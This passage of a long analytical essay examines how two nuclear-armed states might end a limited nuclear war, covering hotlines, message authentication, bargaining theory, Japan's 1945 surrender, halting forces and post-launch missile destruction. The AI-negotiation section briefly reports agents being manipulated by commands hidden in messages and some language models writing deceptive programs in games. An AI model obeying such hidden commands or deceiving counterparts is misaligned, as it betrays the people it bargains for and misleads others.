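3. On the backup network, each relay passes the message to any other relay it can reach, so the message can go around the ones that have been destroyed. The relays might be on ships, balloons or the ground.
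4. The other leader's Puck decrypts the text and sends back a receipt.

The network would carry encrypted traffic all the time, so faults would show up early and an eavesdropper couldn't tell when two leaders had started talking.

The whole process would take about ten minutes at best, according to the Nautilus Institute. A missile takes eight minutes to fly between A and B, so A couldn't count on explaining a stray missile before it landed. The designers suggest storing messages that both sides have translated and agreed on in advance. If one of these meant "we have fired one missile by mistake", A's staff could send it without drafting anything, and B's staff could understand it at once.

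Governments may not trust a system from an American think tank, so the designers publish the code, and each state would build its own devices from parts it trusts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* says the project will also invite experts from around the world to try to break into the system before anyone relies on it.

Progress has been slow. The 2020 plan was to build a prototype Puck within a year, for $10–12 million, and to have the network running for nine to 14 countries within two years. Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (2026) still lists technical development and finding government supporters as next steps, with political and financial help from Switzerland and Germany. The European Leadership Network, which supports the project, considers it ready for nuclear states to evaluate. But the developer of the public code, n2vi, describes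 it in *hotline* as a proof of concept that has exchanged a few messages and is a long way from real-world use.

The most serious objection to a better hotline is that leaders may not use it. Better equipment wouldn't have made Jiang Zemin take Clinton's call. Regular practice might help, and so might an agreed time for a first reply. Freeman and McFarland discuss Ruhl's idea that a text system could let a junior official acknowledge a message without committing the government to an answer. That would suit the Chinese system better than a live conversation between generals.

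A government could also use the line to deceive. B might propose talks to gain a few hours for moving its launchers. Any channel has this risk, and A can limit it by keeping its reserve safe while it talks. Refusing to talk would protect A from this trick but would also prevent it from accepting a genuine offer.

Some of CATALINK's routes would use satellites and cables that armies also use, so an enemy might also damage the network in one of the routine attacks on communications that worry Bracken. The network would be safer if everyone believed that it carried only messages between enemies. The 2020 report made that harder to believe by suggesting that governments might later use the technology for their own nuclear command. The institute now says that CATALINK should stay separate from nuclear command, which seems right, because a network that might be carrying B's launch orders would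 be an obvious target for A.

### Faster translation and better forgeries

AI translation would have saved hours in 1962. AI could also help A's staff draft an offer quickly and check it for phrases that B might take as an insult. How much this speeds up the talks depends on how long the leaders take to decide. Suppose drafting and translating a message takes 30 minutes, sending it takes 10 and B's decision takes three hours. Cutting drafting and translation to five minutes shortens the exchange by only about 11 percent. If B's leader can decide in 20 minutes, the same cut shortens it by about 40 percent.

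A fluent translation can still be wrong. For example, "A will hold its missiles" could mean that A won't fire them or that it won't give them up, and a model's translation may give only one meaning, with no sign that there was another. A should therefore send the original with any translation, so that B's translators can check it.

AI also makes it easier to impersonate a government, though people have done this without it. In November 2008, two days after terrorists attacked Mumbai, a man claiming to be India's foreign minister telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put forces on alert, and India said its minister had made no such call.

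In June 2025, a month after the India–Pakistan ceasefire, an impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing in messages to three foreign ministers. The attempt failed, but it might have been much harder to spot on 10 May, when Rubio really was calling both governments. The possibility of forgery can also do harm by itself, because B may dismiss a genuine call from A's leader as a fake.

### What a secret key can prove

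Cryptography is a good defence against forgery because it doesn't depend on how a message looks or sounds. Suppose officials from A and B met before the war and each took home a copy of the same secret key, a long random number. When A sends a message, its device uses the text and the key to calculate a short code, called an authentication tag, and attaches it. B's device repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the tags match, the message came from a device that has the key, and nobody has altered it on the way, for example by changing "noon" to "midnight".

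One widely used method produces a 128-bit tag, which has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. A forger making a billion guesses a second would need around 5 × 10²¹ years on average to find the right one. An AI system that imitates A's leader perfectly would still have to guess the tag or get hold of the key. Each message should also carry a number or a time, or an enemy could record a genuine offer and send it again later.

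CATALINK requires officials to exchange the keys in person beforehand, so linking all nine nuclear states to one another would take 36 exchanges. A and B could still exchange keys through a neutral embassy once the war had started, but they would lose time and would have to trust the embassy.

Sharing a key also means that B could have produced the tag itself, so B can't prove to a mediator that the offer came from A. A digital signature would solve this, because A would sign the message with a key that only A has, and anyone could check the signature with a second key that A has made public.

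Neither method can get a message through jamming or show that an offer is sincere. A leader who believes a forged damage report can still send an authentic message based on it. A valid tag also doesn't show whether a rebel general has seized the Puck or is holding the president at gunpoint. The designers propose distress codes that a leader under threat could slip into a message, but these work only if the leader writes the message.

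The sender would also find it hard to prove that they can commit their country. CATALINK's developers want to restrict it to heads of government and their official successors, because any doubt about who speaks for a country would defeat its purpose. But even a valid message from a lawful successor wouldn't show B that A's crews will obey the sender.

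## Agreeing on terms

Two governments that can talk to each other still need terms that both prefer to more fighting. Such terms almost always exist, because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) used this observation to explain why wars start, but the same reasoning applies to ending one.

### The range of acceptable deals

Suppose A and B are fighting over a province worth 100 to each of them. If they fight to the end, A has a 0.6 chance of winning all of it, and each side loses 20 whoever wins. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it should prefer any deal that gives it more than 40. B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20, so it should accept any deal that leaves A with less than 80. Both sides are therefore better off with any split that gives A between 40 and 80.

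The width of this range equals the total damage the two sides would suffer by fighting on, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both would prefer to fighting. If each side would suffer 70 in damage, each would do better to hand over the whole province than to fight for it. A few more nuclear explosions could easily do more damage than that. Cities already destroyed don't affect the range, because no deal can bring them back.

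Even when the range is wide, the two leaders still have to agree on one deal within it. Each knows that the other would give up the province rather than lose several more cities, so each has a reason to wait for the other to give in. While they wait, one of their 40 launch units may fire by mistake.

Fearon's argument also assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over. Some prizes, such as a throne, look impossible to divide, but Fearon doubts that this causes many wars, because governments can usually add money or other issues to a deal until both sides will accept it.

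### Why the fighting continues anyway

Leaders know things about their own forces that the enemy doesn't, and they have reasons to exaggerate their strength. If A and B were each certain of winning, each would expect 80 from fighting, and no split of 100 could satisfy both. Fearon gives the example of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians wouldn't have believed a boast, and explaining Japan's plan would have helped them counter it.

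B has the same difficulty with its 20 launch units. If A believes B has only 12, A will demand too much. B could prove its strength by showing A the launchers, but A could then destroy them. B could also claim to have 30, but A would expect that claim whatever the true number was.

In an ordinary war, battles gradually settle such disagreements. The political scientist Branislav Slantchev quotes the historian Geoffrey Blainey's phrase for this, "the stinging ice of reality". In a nuclear war, a country could lose a city each time it learned about its enemy's strength this way.

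The second obstacle is distrust. In *How Wars End*, Reiter argues that governments reject limited terms when they expect the enemy to break them later. In an essay for the website Rorotoko, he gives the example of May 1940, when some of Churchill's colleagues wanted to negotiate with Hitler. Churchill chose to fight on despite poor odds because he expected Hitler to demand the British navy and then do as he liked. A government that distrusts its enemy this much may aim for total victory, which would leave no enemy to break an agreement. Debs (2024) adds that a much stronger side may want to crush its opponent so that it never has to make concessions again, and reinterprets the Pacific War in this way.

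By Reiter's count, about a quarter of wars between 1815 and 1992 ended with the conquest of a state or a change of its regime. Slantchev asks why the other three-quarters didn't, if only total victory reliably removes distrust. Reiter's explanations are that total victory may seem impossible or not worth the losses, that a side may capture land that makes it safe enough, and that an outside power may guarantee the deal. Slantchev finds these reasonable but doesn't see why the two sides have to fight to discover them.

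A has almost no chance of total victory. On the earlier figures, a disarming strike would have about a 1.5 percent chance of destroying all of B's units. A will therefore have to make peace with a government that it distrusts and that can still destroy several of A's cities.

Leaders also worry about what defeat would mean for them personally. In *War and Punishment*, Goemans found that democracies and dictatorships both tend to leave wars they are losing, because their leaders fear angry voters or a coup. Regimes in between, where a few groups share power and shut out everyone else, are more likely to "gamble for resurrection" by fighting on. Suppose B's leader expects to go to prison after any defeat, however small, and fighting on has a 10 percent chance of saving his career. He gains by continuing, even though his country will probably lose more cities.

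Sarah Croco's book *Peace at What Price?* (2015) argues that leaders whom the public can blame for entering a war face a greater risk of punishment for failing to win it. A successor might therefore find it easier to stop. A could also offer B's leader safe exile or a promise not to prosecute. That would be hard to defend to the families of the dead, but it might be a smaller concession than any other A could make.

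Governments often start wars without working out how to end them. Fred Iklé, later a senior Pentagon official under Reagan, wrote *Every War Must End* in 1971 about this failing. Kirkus Reviews highlighted his point that a country rarely has one view of its interests, because every country has hawks and doves. *There is No New Thing Under the Sun* (Bryen, 2019) summarises his advice as setting achievable aims and stopping once they are met.

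In a later preface, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Every War Must End* (2013), Iklé warned against using force merely to demonstrate resolve, because he thought a demonstration would not make a determined enemy withdraw. He was writing about American troops, and a nuclear explosion is far more frightening than the arrival of a division. But his warning still applies to plans that count on one or two nuclear strikes to persuade the enemy to quit. Those plans need to account for an enemy who is equally determined.

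### The fear of being struck first

A ceasefire can fail even if both governments like the terms. Suppose each of B's weapons that lands does 15 points of damage to A, so a strike by all 20 of B's units does 300. A could strike first, but it can find only a little over a third of those units. About 13 would survive and hit back, doing about 200 points of damage. If neither side strikes, A suffers no further damage.

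If A holds fire, its expected loss is 300 times the chance that B attacks. That is greater than 200 only if the chance is above two-thirds, so A should strike first only when it thinks an attack is more likely than that.

Suppose AI helps A track B's launchers, so that only four would survive A's strike. A's loss from striking first falls to 60, and the threshold to 60/300, or one-fifth. If A's leader thinks an attack is 30 percent likely, he would have kept the ceasefire before but would now break it, even though B has done nothing different.

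B's staff can do the same calculation. They know that A is now quicker to strike, which gives B a reason to fire before it loses its weapons, and A knows that too. Schelling called this the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Fearon cites an argument by the political scientist Robert Powell that no such spiral can occur between rational enemies. Fearon himself thinks that two states that both prefer peace could easily settle the matter by talking. That is fair in peacetime, but talking is harder for A and B, which have a damaged communications line, exhausted leaders and recent proof that the other side will use nuclear weapons.

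An advantage to striking first shrinks the range of deals both sides would accept. In the province example, suppose A has a 0.8 chance of winning if it attacks first and a 0.4 chance if B does. A will now hold back only if a deal gives it at least 60, and B only if the deal gives A no more than 60. The range was 40 points wide, but now the only deal both would accept is one that gives A exactly 60. Fearon doubts that this effect often causes wars by itself, but thinks it makes every other obstacle to a deal harder to overcome.

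Good terms could raise A's threshold again. For example, A could promise to keep its drones away from B's launch areas for the first two days. But A would then be less able to see whether B was preparing an attack, so it might worry more.

### Japan in August 1945

Japan's surrender is the only example of a war that ended after nuclear use, and it could have gone wrong at several points. Engelsberg Ideas' *How wars end* describes a Japanese system whose leaders could start a war but didn't know how to end it. The prime minister, the foreign minister, the army and navy ministers and the two chiefs of staff made the most important decisions as a council, and could act only if all six agreed.

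On 26 July the Allies issued the Potsdam Declaration, which demanded unconditional surrender. Japan's leaders delayed their answer because they hoped the Soviet Union, still neutral towards Japan, would mediate. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August killed at least 70,000 people immediately, but the army wanted to investigate before deciding anything. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union declared war and invaded Manchuria, which Japan controlled. The council met that morning and heard during the meeting that a second bomb had hit Nagasaki.

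Three members, including the foreign minister, Togo, wanted to accept the declaration if Japan could keep its emperor. The other three, led by the army minister, Anami, had three more conditions: Japan would disarm its own forces, it would try its own war criminals, and the Allies would not occupy the country. The full cabinet couldn't agree either.

Just before midnight the council met Emperor Hirohito in the palace bomb shelter, and Prime Minister Suzuki took the unprecedented step of asking him to break the tie. Hirohito chose the single condition. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Japan's Struggle to End the War* (1946), which drew on interviews with surviving leaders, reports that the offer went out through Switzerland at about 7 a.m. on 10 August.

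Japan's offer to surrender nearly failed because of its wording. Togo had wanted to protect the emperor and the imperial household, a condition that could have been compatible with an elected government. But as the National Security Archive explains, Hirohito accepted a nationalist's version that protected his "prerogatives" as a sovereign ruler, which Washington would not accept. The American reply, known as the Byrnes note, placed the emperor under the authority of an Allied commander but left open whether the monarchy would continue. Tokyo heard the reply on a San Francisco broadcast more than a day before the official text arrived.

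The cabinet now favoured acceptance by 13 to 3, which still wasn't enough. The two chiefs of staff refused to sign the request for another meeting with the emperor, and spent the night pressing Togo to ask the Americans for a clearer answer. Togo refused because he thought Washington would take the question as a rejection. On 14 August Suzuki bypassed the chiefs by having Hirohito call the meeting himself, and Hirohito again chose to accept. Truman was considering a third atomic bombing only hours before the answer reached him, according to the National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret* (2017).

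That night army officers tried to seize the palace and find the recording in which Hirohito announced his decision. They failed, and Anami killed himself early the next morning. The broadcast went out on 15 August and never used the word "surrender".

According to the historian Richard Frank, writing for the National WWII Museum, Japanese commanders in China and the Southern Area said they would not comply with the surrender. They had between a quarter and a third of all Japanese servicemen, and Hirohito had to send personal emissaries to persuade them. Frank also describes Japanese troops in the Kuril Islands who were winning a battle against a Soviet landing and ignored several orders to cease fire, one of them in the emperor's name, before they obeyed.

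### What persuaded Japan's leaders

Historians disagree about whether the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack did more to make Japan surrender. Frank thinks the bombs did. The Japanese army had planned to make an American invasion so bloody that Washington would offer better terms, but a country with atomic bombs might not need to invade. Hirohito said he decided to surrender because he had lost faith in this plan, the bombing was getting worse and he feared unrest at home. His message to the armed forces on 17 August, however, cited the Soviet attack and left out the atomic bombs. Frank attributes the difference to the audience, since the armies on the Asian mainland faced Soviet troops and had no reason to fear an atomic bomb. He therefore thinks the Soviet attack mattered mainly in persuading those armies to obey.

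Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, gives more weight to the Soviet attack. The day after Hiroshima, Togo cabled his ambassador in Moscow to press again for Soviet help, which suggests that the bomb hadn't changed his policy. The council didn't meet until three days after Hiroshima, when the Soviet Union had already attacked. Hasegawa believes Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before November, but that the bombs alone would not have. He also distrusts some of the testimony his opponents use, because after the war Hirohito's advisers wanted to portray the emperor as a peacemaker.

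In both accounts, Japan's leaders stopped when they lost their last hope of better terms. Frank thinks that hope was a costly battle on the beaches, and Hasegawa thinks it was Soviet mediation. Horror at the number of dead matters less in both accounts, and Hasegawa says the leaders would have sacrificed millions more to keep the imperial system. A's leader might conclude that another strike on B would do little unless it removed whatever B was still counting on.

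The other lesson concerns the emperor's position. In May 1945 Joseph Grew, a senior American diplomat, told Truman that letting the Japanese choose their own political system would give them "a method of saving face". Hasegawa argues that a clear promise of a constitutional monarchy in the Byrnes note could have ended the war two or three days sooner. In *Roundtable XXIII-18* (Stoler, Guthrie-Shimizu and colleagues, 2022), Zachary Shore regards the surrender as conditional because the emperor stayed, while Marc Gallicchio calls it unconditional because the emperor lost his powers. The deal probably worked because both descriptions fit. The throne had seemed impossible to divide, but Japan kept it and the Allies took the power that went with it.

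We should be careful about applying this case to A and B. Japan had already lost 88 percent of its merchant shipping. It had no nuclear weapons, so Truman could wait from 10 to 14 August for an answer without fearing for any American city, and the officers who broke into the palace could not have captured a nuclear launcher. Japan's emperor could also overrule the army, though he still needed envoys to make his decision effective. B's president may not have that authority.

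### Three kinds of terms

In the province example, suppose A's troops hold 70 percent of the province today and held half of it before the war.

| Terms | A's share | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire in place | 70 | Nobody has to move, so it can start within hours | B may plan to take the land back, and other states may conclude that nuclear strikes pay |
| Return to earlier lines | 50 | Neither side gains from the war | Troops have to withdraw while they still fear attack, and A gives up land it paid for |
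| Surrender of B | 100 | B can't easily break the deal later | B does better by fighting on, and its leader may lose everything |

The first two fall inside the range of 40 to 80, but surrender doesn't. If each side would lose 70 by fighting on, B would in theory rather give up the province than continue, but so would A. A therefore has no better claim to demand surrender than B. The demand would also be dangerous, because it would give B's leader less reason to hold back his remaining weapons.

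It is probably safest to stop in place first and argue about the lines later. In Korea the two sides fought for another 15 months, with the front hardly moving, because they couldn't agree on what to do with prisoners of war. According to Slantchev, they ended up with essentially the deal on offer more than a year earlier. A and B's first agreement should cover only what affects the firing, and leave out issues such as prisoners, compensation and blame. The drawback is that temporary lines can last, as Korea's has for more than 70 years, but that is still much better than a nuclear war.

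### Revenge, face and allies

Cimbala compares how people might react to a nuclear attack to the American response to 11 September 2001. He expects the public to demand a "Carthaginian peace", one that destroys the enemy as Rome destroyed Carthage.

A desire for revenge can eliminate every deal that both sides would accept. With the original figures, if punishing B by fighting on is worth 30 to A's public, the least A will accept rises from 40 to 70. If B's public feels the same way, the most B will let A have falls from 80 to 50, which leaves no acceptable deal. The much greater harm of nuclear war would restore the range, but only if angry people take that harm into account. A government could offer its public something other than another strike, such as an international inquiry into who ordered the attacks. It might also ask for a pause of a few days to rescue survivors, which is easier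 to defend than peace with the enemy.

Terms also have to let each leader claim some success. A neutral state can help by putting its own name on the proposal, so that A and B each accept the neutral state's plan rather than the enemy's. They could announce it at the same minute, so that neither appears to have given in first. In May 2025 India and Pakistan stopped fighting while telling their publics quite different stories about why.

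Allies can delay or block an agreement. On the night of 10 August 1945, the American ambassador in Moscow needed Soviet approval for the reply to Japan. The Soviet foreign minister raised the question of a Soviet supreme commander in Tokyo alongside the American one, and agreed to the text only after the ambassador pressed him hard. Elizabeth Stanley's book on Korea argues that Stalin kept China in the Korean War because it suited him, and that peace became possible only after he died in March 1953. Slantchev, who reviews the book, is sceptical because it isn't clear how Stalin could have forced China to keep fighting.

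The problem would be worse if the allies had their own nuclear weapons. Cimbala imagines a war in which China backs Pakistan, while Russia or the United States backs India. A ceasefire between India and Pakistan would then have to cover their backers' forces too, because India might not be able to tell a Chinese strike from a Pakistani one. But a powerful ally could guarantee the terms, which is one of Reiter's remedies for distrust.

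### AI as negotiator and mediator

There is no public record of an AI system settling the terms of any war. The evidence comes from experiments, nearly all about money or domestic politics.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, describes one of the largest tests of AI negotiation, a competition run at MIT. Participants wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with one another more than 180,000 times. Warm agents, which asked questions and expressed thanks, did better overall, though dominant agents were good at getting a larger share for themselves. Some participants found tricks that don't work on people, such as hiding commands in a message to make the other agent give something away, and an enemy would try the same in a war.

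A more capable model can also give its owner an advantage that the other side doesn't notice. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Employees with a stronger model got better deals, and those with a weaker one didn't seem to realise they had done worse. If B discovered a week into the ceasefire that A had got better terms because its model was more capable, B would have a good reason to abandon the agreement.

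AI mediators have had some success with groups of ordinary people. In 2024, a team at Google DeepMind tested a system called the Habermas Machine on several thousand British participants. People wrote down their opinions on divisive subjects, and the system drafted a statement that the group might support. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The advantage was modest, and the participants, unlike governments trying to end a nuclear war, had not attacked each other.

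In June 2020, during the war in Yemen, the United Nations used AI software to hold an online discussion with more than 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire and other steps towards peace. In 2025 NPR reported that researchers at CSIS were building a tool to look for possible agreement between Russia and Ukraine. They had given it hundreds of peace treaties and news reports on each side's position. Neither project let AI choose the terms or tested whether using it would help two leaders agree sooner.

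AI is most likely to help when there are many issues and the two sides care about different ones. Suppose A and B are arguing over a port and a range of hills. The port is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and the hills are worth 20 to A and 60 to B. Splitting both in half gives each side 40, while giving A the port and B the hills gives each side 60. People can see this trade at once, but with 30 issues there are over a billion ways to award each one to A or B, and software could find good packages much faster than a tired staff.

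A mediator can find these trades only if both sides tell it the truth, and they have reasons not to. In the province example, A would accept 40 and B would let A have as much as 80. If A tells the mediator it needs 65 and B says it can offer only 55, the mediator will find no deal. A better model can't fix this, because the problem is what the two governments choose to tell it. The problem may get worse if each government fears that the other could extract its true minimum from the mediator.

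AI drafting tools could quickly check a text for contradictions, missing deadlines and wording that differs between the two languages. But the Byrnes note worked partly because it was vague. It let Hirohito believe that the Japanese could decide the future of the throne, although Washington had promised nothing. Software that removed the ambiguity might have prolonged the war. Orders about weapons, though, must be exact, because "noon" has to mean the same minute to everyone. A drafting tool should therefore flag each ambiguity and let the negotiators decide whether to keep it.

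Language models might also be poor advisers on concessions. In Payne's tournament they never made one, although the rules gave them little reason to. A model might advise A to hold out for 75 instead of accepting 65, which would be reasonable in a house sale, but here the extra 10 might take three more days of talks, each with a chance of a false alarm.

### Whether AI could make promises easier to trust

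Fearon's distrust problem exists because no court can force A and B to keep their word. Computer scientists have shown that software can overcome this problem in some simple games. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program to choose for them, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. One such program cooperates only if the other program is identical to it. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to a different program.

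Language models can write programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had models submit code for simple games and read their opponents' code. Some programs cooperated, but others were deceptive.

The idea would be very hard to apply to launchers. A would have to prove that the code it showed B was the code that controlled its weapons, and that no general could override it. Even if A could prove this, it would have handed the decision to fire to a program, with all the dangers of automated retaliation. B would also have to let A inspect its most secret equipment during a war.

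Smaller promises are better candidates. A neutral bank could hold money for rebuilding B's port and release it automatically in stages, as long as no new explosion had occurred. B would lose the remaining money if it broke the ceasefire, and A couldn't withhold it out of spite. This would need a reliable record of explosions and very little AI. But it wouldn't deter a leader who expected to be attacked within the hour.

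AI may do more for trust by helping to detect violations, since A can accept a doubtful promise if it will find out quickly when B breaks it. But the same systems could show A where B's launchers are, which could make A more willing to strike first. A and B might therefore want a neutral party to run the monitoring and report violations without revealing where the launchers are.

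## Halting the forces and checking the ceasefire

Suppose A and B have agreed to stop where they are at noon. Each government has to send an order that its crews will receive, believe and obey, and then convince the other side that they have obeyed it. The order should cancel any earlier instruction to fire if contact fails. It also needs a secret code that an enemy can't forge. The U.S. Air Force's 1998 nuclear doctrine restricts access to the codes for ending nuclear operations as tightly as to the codes for starting them.

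### One order for four kinds of force

Bombers are the easiest forces to stop. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe them as recallable, unlike missiles on land or at sea. Cimbala adds that bombers could fly to "fail safe" points and wait there for a confirming order before attacking. Under that rule, a bomber whose radio fails turns back, which helps the ceasefire. The crew still need an undamaged runway and enough fuel to reach it.

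Nobody can recall a missile, so the halt order has to reach the crew before they fire, and there may be very little time. Brown and Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate* puts the American launch process at two minutes for a land-based missile and twelve for one on a submarine. A's leader should therefore stop issuing launch orders well before noon. The halt order should also tell crews to make a launch slower, for example by lowering the missile or locking away the launch keys.

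A submarine may raise an antenna only at set times, to stay hidden. If A's submarine listens every eight hours and last listened just before A sent the order, it won't hear about the ceasefire until about eight in the evening. Until then, the crew will follow the instructions they sailed with.

Commanders of short-range units near the front may already have permission to fire, so the order to them has to withdraw that permission as well as stop the shooting. Davis recommended in 2019 that the United States should not let release authority pass down through several levels of command, except as an option in an ongoing war. A ceasefire would come during such a war, when the authority could already have been passed down. A's government would need an up-to-date list of everyone who held it, and confirmation from each of them that they had given it up.

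### Twenty crews

If each of A's 20 units receives and obeys an order with probability 0.98, an average of 19.6 would carry out a launch order, which A's generals would consider a success. But a halt order has to work on all 20, and the chance of that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 percent. If B's units are equally reliable, the chance that all 40 stop is about 45 percent.

Repeating the order helps only with crews who would obey if they heard it. Suppose half of the 2 percent failure rate comes from missed messages and half from refusals. If A repeats the order until every crew has heard it, the chance that all 20 comply rises to 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

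Peter Hayes, the director of the Nautilus Institute, obtained a US Strategic Command instruction for grading the peacetime reliability of the radio link between command aircraft and missile silos. Hayes (2026) explains in *ANALYSIS OF USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* that a link is graded green if it works 99 percent of the time and red if it works less than 96 percent of the time. If A had 20 separate links at the green standard, all 20 would be working at once about 82 percent of the time. At 96 percent, all 20 would be working at once only about 44 percent of the time.

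These grades concern launching. The instruction also requires the armed services to estimate how often crews would receive a valid launch order and carry it out, but Hayes mentions no matching estimate for an order to stop. He also doubts that peacetime tests are a good guide to performance in war. He cites Ashton Carter, who argued in 1987 that communication links would fail and recover as aircraft moved, batteries ran down and explosions disturbed the atmosphere, so a single probability would mean very little. A's leader wouldn't know whether the true figure was 0.98 or 0.8.

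### When a missile flies anyway

Suppose a quarter of the units that fail to comply go on to launch. Each unit then has a 0.5 percent chance of launching after noon, and the chance that at least one of the 40 units launches is about 18 percent, even though both leaders want peace.

B's leader would have about eight minutes before the incoming warhead landed. Sensors can't show whether a warhead is armed, as War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* points out. If B assumes a trick and fires back at once, the war restarts.

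B's leader has good reason to wait. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 percent chance that A plans to break the ceasefire, and a one in five chance that such an attack would open with a single missile. The chance of a deliberate single shot is then 1 percent. The chance that A is sincere but one of its units fires anyway is about 9 percent. A lone missile is therefore about nine times as likely to be a stray as a deliberate attack.

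The two sides could prepare for this when they agree on the ceasefire. Very little has been published about the details, so the following arrangements are mostly inference.

A grace period would be a fixed time after noon in which neither side treats a single launch as a breach. It should last until the slowest unit has received the order and any missile it fired beforehand has landed. If that unit is a submarine that checks for messages every eight hours, the period would end at about ten past eight. Either side could exploit the grace period to launch a missile deliberately without being held in breach. The allowance should therefore cover only one missile per side, and only if the government responsible reports the launch within a few minutes.

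A could also tell B in advance which of its units are out of contact. A missile from one of those units would then look much more like an accident. But A would be identifying units that can't receive a warning, and B might attack them. A safer method is for A to give B an encrypted list before noon and hand over the key only if a listed unit fires. B could then check that A had written the list beforehand. A could still cheat by listing a unit it meant to use, so both sides should agree on a low limit on entries.

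Finally, the sides could agree on how the victim of a stray launch will respond. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) proposed that an American president under attack should be able to order a delayed response, to avoid both reacting to a false alarm and failing to answer a real attack. B could similarly promise to keep its nuclear weapons on the ground for six hours while A explains. As a penalty, A might then have to stand down two units where satellites can see them. No such penalty would satisfy B's public if the stray missile had destroyed a city, but B's leader might still find it easier to hold back if he had already signed an agreement to do so.

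### Commanders who refuse to stop

A commander who ignores a halt order may be seeking revenge, or may believe that the order is forged. A commander who suspects forgery needs a way to check the order, such as a call to a senior officer whose voice he knows and a code that the enemy couldn't have. In 1945, Hirohito had to send envoys to persuade distant armies that he meant his order to stop fighting.

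For the first kind, A has to rely on safeguards it set up earlier. American rules require at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, so a rogue commander needs help. According to the Arms Control Association, the software safeguards on American nuclear systems make it far easier to block a launch than to enable one. A small state's mobile launcher may have neither protection, and a crew who have lost their families may side with their commander.

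A's government can still replace the mutinous commander with his deputy, cut off the unit's fuel and send loyal troops. It should probably tell B as well. That is humiliating and reveals that a unit is out of control, but it gives B an explanation before any missile arrives. B might offer to destroy the launcher with conventional weapons. A would be wise to try its own troops first, because a B air strike on A's soil could persuade other commanders to join the mutiny.

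### Destroying a missile after launch

A government could also stop a stray missile by destroying it in flight. The physicist Sherman Frankel worked out how this might be done. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, proposed the following steps:

1. Satellites or sensors near the launch site detect the launch and alert a control centre.
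2. Someone with the legal authority to order a launch decides that nobody authorised this one.
3. The centre sends a secret number to the missile, normally by satellite.
4. The missile compares it with a stored copy, and a match sets off the destruct device.
5. The government tells the target country the missile's position and path, so that its radars can watch.

Test missiles already carry such devices, because a missile that veers off course could land on people. Frankel reports that a safety officer came within seconds of destroying a Trident II submarine missile during one test. For Minuteman III tests, the Air Force uses ordinary missiles from its operational fleet of about 400, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Conducts Unarmed ICBM Launch as Trump Ponders Nuclear Tests* (2025).

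The main objection to these devices is that an enemy might obtain the signal and destroy a whole attack in mid-air. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* (Allen and Levin, 2024) recounts that Strategic Air Command refused them for this reason. One of its commanders, General Thomas Power, feared that enemy agents could use them to "dud" the weapons. The fear has some basis, since *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reported that American officials were themselves considering cyberattacks to disable enemy missiles before launch.

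Frankel replied that nobody could guess the number in time. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, and if the missile accepts only 100 attempts, an enemy has about one chance in 43 million. Theft is a bigger danger. Frankel suggested splitting each code between several sites, and adding a second code that permanently disables the destruct device once the leader has made an irrevocable decision to attack.

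That second code creates a problem for a ceasefire. If A had switched off the devices on all its missiles when it entered the nuclear war, it couldn't destroy a stray missile afterwards. To keep that ability, A would have to switch off each missile's device only as it fired that missile.

B also has to see that the missile is gone. Silently disarming the warhead would be the cheapest method, but the missile would look just as dangerous on B's radar. A conventional explosion could be faked, leaving the warhead intact. Frankel's most convincing proof was a very small nuclear explosion in space, which satellites could confirm by its X-rays. But a nuclear explosion during a ceasefire, even one that hurt no one, would probably not reassure people, and it might damage satellites that both sides needed for monitoring.

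Allen and Levin, a retired Marine Corps general and a technology executive, argue that modern encryption resolves the old objection, and they want the device installed on America's new Sentinel missile. An intercontinental missile's flight leaves a fairly long time to use it. The engines burn for about five minutes, and the missile then coasts for 20 to 25 more. Hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals only near the end of the flight.

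A missile takes eight minutes to fly between A and B. If detection takes one minute and the last minute is unusable, A has six minutes to decide and send the code. A ceasefire makes the decision much easier because every launch after noon is unauthorised. A's leader could give a duty officer standing permission to destroy anything that takes off, which is far less dangerous than delegating the power to fire a missile.

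A leader who thinks he can cancel an attack may also be quicker to order one. Frankel considered this unlikely, but noted that the device would make launch on warning more credible by giving leaders about 20 extra minutes to change their minds. That could tempt a government to fire on warnings it would otherwise have checked first.

The idea has had prominent support for decades. Cole (2001), in *Strategic Weapons*, reported that former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and others to adopt it as a cheaper and more effective protection than missile defence. A 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow already obliged each to make every effort to destroy or render harmless a weapon launched by accident. But Frankel found no official American study of how to do this, and Allen and Levin wrote in 2024 that the United States still had no such capability. A and B couldn't fit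 the devices during a war, so they would probably have to do without them.

### What each side can see

Nuclear explosions are the easiest violations to detect. The organisation set up for the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty runs a worldwide network of stations that detect shocks in the ground, sea and air and sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of these stations would be far from the war. Launches are harder to detect without warning satellites, and preparations for a launch are harder still.

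| Source | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
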